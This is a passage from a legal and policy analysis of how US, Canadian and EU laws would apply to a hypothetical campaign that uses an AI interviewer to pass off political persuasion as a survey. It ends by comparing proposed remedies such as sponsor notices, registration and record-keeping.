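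The case shows that a regulator can judge a call by its purpose, even if the caller describes it as a survey. However, the telemarketing rule would not cover the imagined campaign, because its sponsor wants votes and is not selling anything. The campaign's 200,000 calls would also be less than 2% of the number the cruise companies placed in a single day, so a regulator that watches for unusual call volumes might never notice them.

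### Canada's voter contact registry

Canada requires callers to declare their purpose during elections. Parliament created the Voter Contact Registry in 2014, after fraudulent automated calls in the 2011 federal election sent voters in Guelph, Ontario, to the wrong polling place. Calling firms, the clients who hire them and groups that use automated calls must register with the telecommunications regulator within 48 hours of the first call. This rule covers calls that promote or oppose a party or candidate and calls that collect voters' views. Callers must also keep their scripts and recordings.

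In the imagined campaign, this would give investigators the client's name and a written declaration that the calls were a poll, which they could compare with the AI's instructions. Honest pollsters would have to do some paperwork, but they could still interview people without opening the call with a statement that biases the answers.

There is little evidence that the registry works. No published study appears to have tested whether it has helped to catch anyone who registered persuasion as polling, and a dishonest sponsor may not register at all. The Guelph conviction in August 2014 came from an investigation that began long before the registry existed. The duty to register applies only during a federal election period, so a campaign that began earlier would escape it. The registry also dates from a time when callers read from scripts. An AI interviewer's conversations all differ, so the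 law would need to require the model's written instructions.

### Choosing a rule before the vote

| Rule | Does it reach the sponsor? | Can it work before the vote? | Does it spare honest research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire's push-poll law | The statement must name the payer, but the settlements came from contractors | Yes, if an early inquiry stops the calls | Yes, since 2014 |
| Consent to artificial voices | Yes, if investigators can trace the calls | Blocking can, fines cannot | No |
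| Ban on deceptive caller ID | Yes, if the sponsor arranged the false number | Rarely | Yes |
| FTC telemarketing rule | Only a sponsor that sells something | Not in the cruise case | Yes |
| Canada's registry | Yes, if the client registers truthfully | In principle | Mostly |

An American official who hears of the imagined campaign should first check whether the people called gave consent, because the firm either has records of it or does not. The official can ask for those records on the first day, and ask phone companies to trace the calls while the firm prepares its answer. In a state with a push-poll law, the attorney general can separately demand the name of whoever is paying for the campaign. If the firm is running a neutral survey without consent, it has still broken federal law, but the official has no reason to warn voters about manipulation.

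Legislators could close the main gap in New Hampshire's law by extending it to long conversations as well as short ones, and to questions about ballot measures. The exemption for genuine research would still protect message tests. The law could apply only above a fixed number of completed interviews, set lower for a town than for a state, so that small pollsters don't have to prove they did nothing wrong.

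## Applying laws on bots, manipulative AI and political advertising

A sponsor can avoid the American consent rule for AI voices by texting people instead of calling them. Suppose that three weeks before the same election for governor, the sponsor in New Hampshire texts 200,000 people an invitation to an "issue survey" about taxes. Those who reply, or follow a link to a web chat, get the same mix of neutral questions and arguments. The interviewer never discloses that it is an AI or who is paying.

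At the usual rate of one conversation per hundred people contacted, the sponsor gets 2,000 conversations. A two-point effect would gain its candidate about 40 votes, and at the Wisconsin price the texts would cost about $14,000. If the same campaign ran in California, New Jersey, North Dakota or the European Union, it would face laws written for bots or AI. The American laws mostly require disclosing that the interviewer is artificial. European law requires more, but parts of it are hard to apply to a changed vote.

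### State laws on bots

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has made it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity. The operator must also be trying to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote.

The imagined sponsor wants to influence votes, and calling the conversation a survey plausibly deceives people about its content. Intent to mislead them about the AI is harder to prove, because the interviewer simply does not disclose that it is one. The case would be stronger if the interviewer had a human name and an invented life story. The law may also not cover text messages, since its definition of "online" refers to websites and applications.

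Schwartz (2019) pointed out soon after the law passed that it has significant limitations. The most important here is that an operator who discloses the bot is not liable under the section. An interviewer could open with "I am a bot conducting a neutral survey for a university" and comply, even if the survey was not neutral and no university was involved.

Voters can't sue under California's bot law. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law instead. The bot law exempts companies that provide services to online platforms.

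AB 410, a bill to tighten California's bot disclosure law, stalled in the legislature in August 2025. It would have required bots to disclose that they are bots before an interaction and to answer truthfully when people ask (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410 (Wilson)*, 2025). The committee approved it 13–0, but the bill's new civil penalty could have brought the courts significant costs, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The bill would have helped a suspicious respondent find out that the interviewer was an AI, but not who was paying for the interview.

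New Jersey has a simpler law, which the governor approved in January 2020. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) requires anyone who uses an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question to disclose the bot at the outset. Investigators do not have to prove an intent to mislead. The sponsor could still argue that attacking one candidate is not soliciting support for the other, and that a text message is not "online", because this act also defines the term by reference to websites and applications.

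The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each one after that. The act does not define what counts as one offence. If the whole campaign is one offence, the sponsor owes less than a fifth of what it spent on texts. If each conversation is a separate offence, it owes about $20 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the campaign, which may matter more than the fine when the vote is three weeks away.

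A pending New Jersey bill, A4729, would cover texts more clearly. It applies to chatbots that use generative AI to tell voters about a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions or qualifications, or about practical matters such as polling places. The National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) reports that the chatbot would have to identify itself as generative AI before giving this information. The penalties would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. The bill might not cover an interviewer that discussed only the merits of a zoning measure, although the existing act covers ballot questions. The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 11 May 2026, and LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) records no later action.

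The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) passed with no votes against and took effect in August 2025. It requires political content that uses AI to impersonate a human "visually or audibly" to carry the disclaimer "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." It covers ballot measures as well as candidates. Content that uses AI solely to generate text is exempt, so the imagined survey would probably need no disclaimer, but the same interview in a human-sounding voice would.

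The North Dakota and California statutes are narrower than NPR reported in July 2026, when it said that campaigns in both states must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosing this in the first message is sensible, but an official who relied on NPR's report could accuse a campaign of breaking a rule that does not apply to it.

### The European duty to disclose an AI

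Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers text. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change this date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that national authorities can now enforce the duty. Only the separate rule on machine-readable marks gave existing systems extra time, until 2 December.

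A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A sponsor that builds an AI interviewer for its own use is therefore the provider, but if it rents a finished one, the duty falls on the vendor. Article 50 still applies if the system uses a freely available model, or if it is run from outside the EU but its output is meant for people inside it.

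The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission expects authorities to apply Article 50. They answer several defences that the sponsor might try:

| Defence | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows that surveys use AI now | General awareness of AI is not enough; almost no doubt may remain |
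| The terms and conditions mention it | People need the information in the conversation itself |
| The interviewer calls itself an assistant | A generic word like "assistant" is insufficient on its own |
| An employee can step in at any time | Only outputs that people properly review and send themselves are exempt |
| The project is research | The exemption covers systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development |

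The Wisconsin text that introduced "a virtual assistant" might therefore not satisfy European law. The European research exemption is also much narrower than Maine's primary-purpose test, and a sponsor cannot qualify by adding some research to a persuasion campaign. Most commercial pollsters probably can't qualify either, so they should disclose their AI interviewers.

One clear notice at the start is usually enough under the guidelines. The system must also identify itself if someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

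The Commission goes further for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or managing correspondence. It says they should disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI. An interviewer that a campaign sends to talk to voters could reasonably count as an agent. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring sponsor disclosure, but it is a weak basis for a prosecution. Article 50 itself requires only that people be told about the AI, and the EU's Court of Justice might decide that the Commission has added a duty the Act doesn't contain. A campaign might also be able to comply by naming a front group.

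Article 50 also requires labels on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Commission does not count private correspondence or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user as published, so this requirement probably doesn't cover a one-to-one interview either.

Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can fine an offender up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A new research company with a turnover of €100,000 could therefore be fined at most €3,000, unless the authority could show that a larger organisation was the real provider.

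### The ban on manipulative AI

An interviewer that discloses that it is an AI may still be illegal under Article 5 of the same Act, because the European Commission notes that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful. Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

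Presenting persuasion as a survey may well count as a deceptive technique. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* cites the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who distinguishes five forms of AI influence and gives a positive connotation only to persuasion, which works through logical reasoning. A disguised interview can combine sound arguments with a false account of its purpose, and a regulator would object to that false account even if the sponsor defended the interview by pointing to its arguments.

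Material distortion is harder to show, because if two people in a hundred change their vote, the other 98 have apparently still made up their own minds. The regulator's best evidence would be the written instructions, since the condition covers the aim of distorting behaviour as well as the effect. The regulator would still have to show that the deception impaired people's judgement, and no experiment has yet measured how much the disguise adds to the persuasive effect.

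The largest obstacle is the requirement to show significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests. A voter who chooses a different candidate for governor has not obviously suffered any of these. A regulator could argue that the harm falls on the electorate as a group, and that the Act aims to protect democracy. That argument is strongest if the interviewer told voters the wrong polling day or frightened them into staying at home, and weakest if it made a one-sided case about taxes.

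The Commission has also published guidelines on Article 5. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, writes that they are not binding, and that they connect the ban with preventing harmful AI-driven advertising. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, so a regulator has reason to try the argument in a serious case, though it should not be the only charge.

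The Act's list of high-risk systems may fit better. It includes AI meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to its output. Providers of such systems will have to register them in an EU database and keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, a provider that calls its product a survey tool will not volunteer that it belongs on the list, and an investigator will have to find the instructions to prove that it does.

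### Whether a fake survey is political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) offers a simpler route because it does not depend on harm or on the use of AI. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages prepared or distributed by any means, normally for payment, in-house or as part of a campaign. Such a message qualifies as political advertising if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting on their behalf, unless it is purely private or commercial. It also qualifies if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, referendum or law-making process.

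The imagined interview very probably meets this definition even if it is called a survey, because the label doesn't change who paid for it or what it was for. If a party or candidate paid for it, investigators don't have to prove that it was designed to influence the vote. If a company or campaign group paid, investigators need evidence of that aim, such as the AI's instructions or a transcript in which the AI argues against the respondent's answers.

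The EU already requires every political advertisement to carry a clear label and a notice with further details. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* mentions the sponsor's contact details, and Pulse-Z, a European news site, adds the payer, the purpose, the amount spent and any election involved. An interviewer that gave this information could not pass as a neutral pollster. These rules come close to requiring disclosure of sponsor and intent, although the label need not state that the AI is instructed to change the person's mind.

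The main objection is that the definition covers too much. Simon, writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, warned before the law applied that its vague wording could include advocacy campaigns and civic discussions. Honest polling has a similar problem, because the claims in a message test commissioned by a party are messages on behalf of a political actor, yet labelling them would distort the answers. The regulation was not written with conversations in mind, and authorities should not apply it to a message test of a few hundred people.

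### Political opinions as personal data

The 2,000 conversations would also give the sponsor a record of what identifiable people think about taxes and a candidate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats political opinions as a special category of data, along with health and religion. A sponsor generally needs a specific legal ground to record them, which for a survey is usually the person's explicit consent. The sponsor must also tell people who controls the data and what the data are for.

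A voter who agreed to an "issue survey" has not given informed consent to being profiled for a political campaign. Data protection authorities can therefore act without deciding whether the interviewer changed any votes. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and can order it to stop using the data, which would prevent the sponsor from using it to send canvassers to the voters who wavered.

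The political advertising regulation also limits the data that can be used to target people online. According to Pulse-Z, a campaign may use only data that came directly from the individual, with "explicit and separate consent solely for political advertising", and it has become nearly impossible to build a lawful database of potential voters. A sponsor that chose its web-chat respondents from a purchased list would break the regulation before the interview began.

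Data protection law also has a gap, because it requires the sponsor to be honest about why it records the answers, which is not quite the same as why it holds the interview. A web chat that collects no names, numbers or other identifying details may fall outside the law entirely, though it can still persuade. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI amendments became law.

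### Hiding a sale instead of a campaign

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions and omissions, including hiding the commercial purpose of an approach when this is likely to affect what a consumer buys. Sugging, or selling under the guise of research, fits that description whether a person or an AI asks the questions, and telling respondents that the interviewer is an AI does not make it lawful. The directive does not protect the respondents in the imagined campaign, because a vote is not a purchase. Fundraising is less clear, because a charity asking for donations may not count as a trader.

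New Jersey is considering a bill, A4730, that would give American consumers part of this protection by making it consumer fraud for a business to let people believe a generative AI is human. According to the National Law Review, a first offence could bring a penalty of up to $10,000, and people who lost money could sue for three times their loss. However, a business could comply with the bill by disclosing the AI at the start, which would not be enough under the European directive.

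### What "I am an AI" leaves hidden

Suppose the imagined sponsor takes legal advice and adds "I am an AI interviewer" to the start of every conversation, but changes nothing else.

| Law | Would it cover the original text or web survey? | Does the added sentence satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Web chat, if the sponsor meant to mislead; texts doubtful | Yes |
| New Jersey's bot law | Web chat probably; texts doubtful | Yes |
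| New Jersey's bill A4729 | Yes, if it becomes law | Probably |
| North Dakota's rule | Probably not | No disclaimer needed for text |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Yes, unless courts accept the duty to name the sponsor |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only with significant harm | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | Very probably | No |
| GDPR | Yes, if people are identifiable | No |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No, because nothing is for sale | Does not apply |

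In the American states, a single sentence disclosing that the interviewer is an AI would put the campaign largely outside the scope of these laws. The sponsor would probably not lose many votes by including it, since labels that disclose only the use of AI have had little effect on persuasion.

The EU has rules that go beyond labelling AI, but several authorities divide the work of enforcing them. A voter's complaint to the market surveillance authority about an undisclosed AI may never reach the authority that deals with political advertising. An official who receives such a complaint should also send it to the data protection and political advertising authorities.

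### Four ways to close the gap

Legislators could require AI interviewers to name their sponsor and aim, make large interview programmes register, make operators keep instructions and transcripts, or hold vendors liable. The table compares how each would work against a sponsor that wants to cheat.

| Duty | Can it help before the vote? | If the sponsor ignores it | In a small town |
|---|---|---|---|
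| Name the sponsor and aim | Yes, respondents can refuse or resist | The missing notice is easy to prove | Works as well as in a state |
| Register | Yes, investigators know whom to ask | Failing to register is an offence in itself | Needs a low threshold |
| Keep instructions and transcripts | Only if the authority acts quickly | Investigators can penalise missing records | Works as well as in a state |
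| Hold vendors liable | Yes, the vendor may refuse the work | Still works, if there is a vendor | Works if the sponsor hires help |

**Requiring a full notice of the sponsor and aim** would have changed the imagined campaign most. If the notice halved the effect, as one did in a text experiment, the 40 votes would fall to 20, and fewer still if some people declined to talk. Prosecutors would have a simple case against a sponsor that left the notice out, provided they could obtain the interviewer's instructions. The main objection is that naming the sponsor at the start can spoil an honest poll. A law could address this by requiring the full notice only when the interviewer has been instructed or trained to change opinions. Other surveys could name the sponsor at the end. In the United States, courts would also have to accept that the government may require a political speaker to make this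 statement.

**Registration** would have given an official the sponsor's name and declared purpose on the day the texts went out, much as Canada's registry aims to do for calls. The threshold should depend on the number of people contacted, not the number of conversations completed, because the imagined campaign texted 200,000 people but held only 2,000 conversations, not many more than a large honest poll. The objection is that registration burdens honest firms, while dishonest sponsors stay away or register a false purpose. A sponsor might also quote its registration number to respondents as if the state had approved the survey. A register would be most useful if officials checked a few entries against transcripts during each campaign, and if researchers could use it to show that they have nothing to hide.

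**Keeping instructions and transcripts** would have made a later inquiry possible, but it would probably not have saved any of the 40 votes unless fear of that inquiry deterred the sponsor. EU law already requires companies that provide political advertising services to keep records of their contracts and payments for seven years, but those records need not show what an AI was instructed to do. The transcripts would take up little storage. At the length of a typical chat in Chen and colleagues' second survey, all 2,000 conversations would come to about 1.7 million words, which fits easily on a phone. The more serious objection is privacy, since the law would oblige campaigns to hold a file of named people's political opinions that someone could steal or misuse. Removing names and setting a deletion date, as an honest research firm would, reduces that risk, but the law should exempt transcripts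 that an investigator has requested.

**Vendor liability** would matter most after the election, when a sponsor may have dissolved its front company but the vendor usually still exists and has a business to protect. New Hampshire collected its push-poll settlements from contractors, so the approach can work. Both American bot laws, however, exempt companies that provide online services. The case for exempting them is reasonable, because a company that only carries texts or supplies a general-purpose model can't easily tell persuasion from research, and might turn away every political survey if it feared large fines. A fairer rule would make vendors liable if they wrote the persuasive instructions, knew about them, or carried on after an authority had warned them. It would not cover a sponsor that runs its own model and sends its own texts.

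If a legislature can pass only one of these measures, it should require the notice of sponsor and aim, but the same law should also require the AI's instructions to be kept. Without them, a sponsor accused of hiding its aim can say that it was only asking questions.
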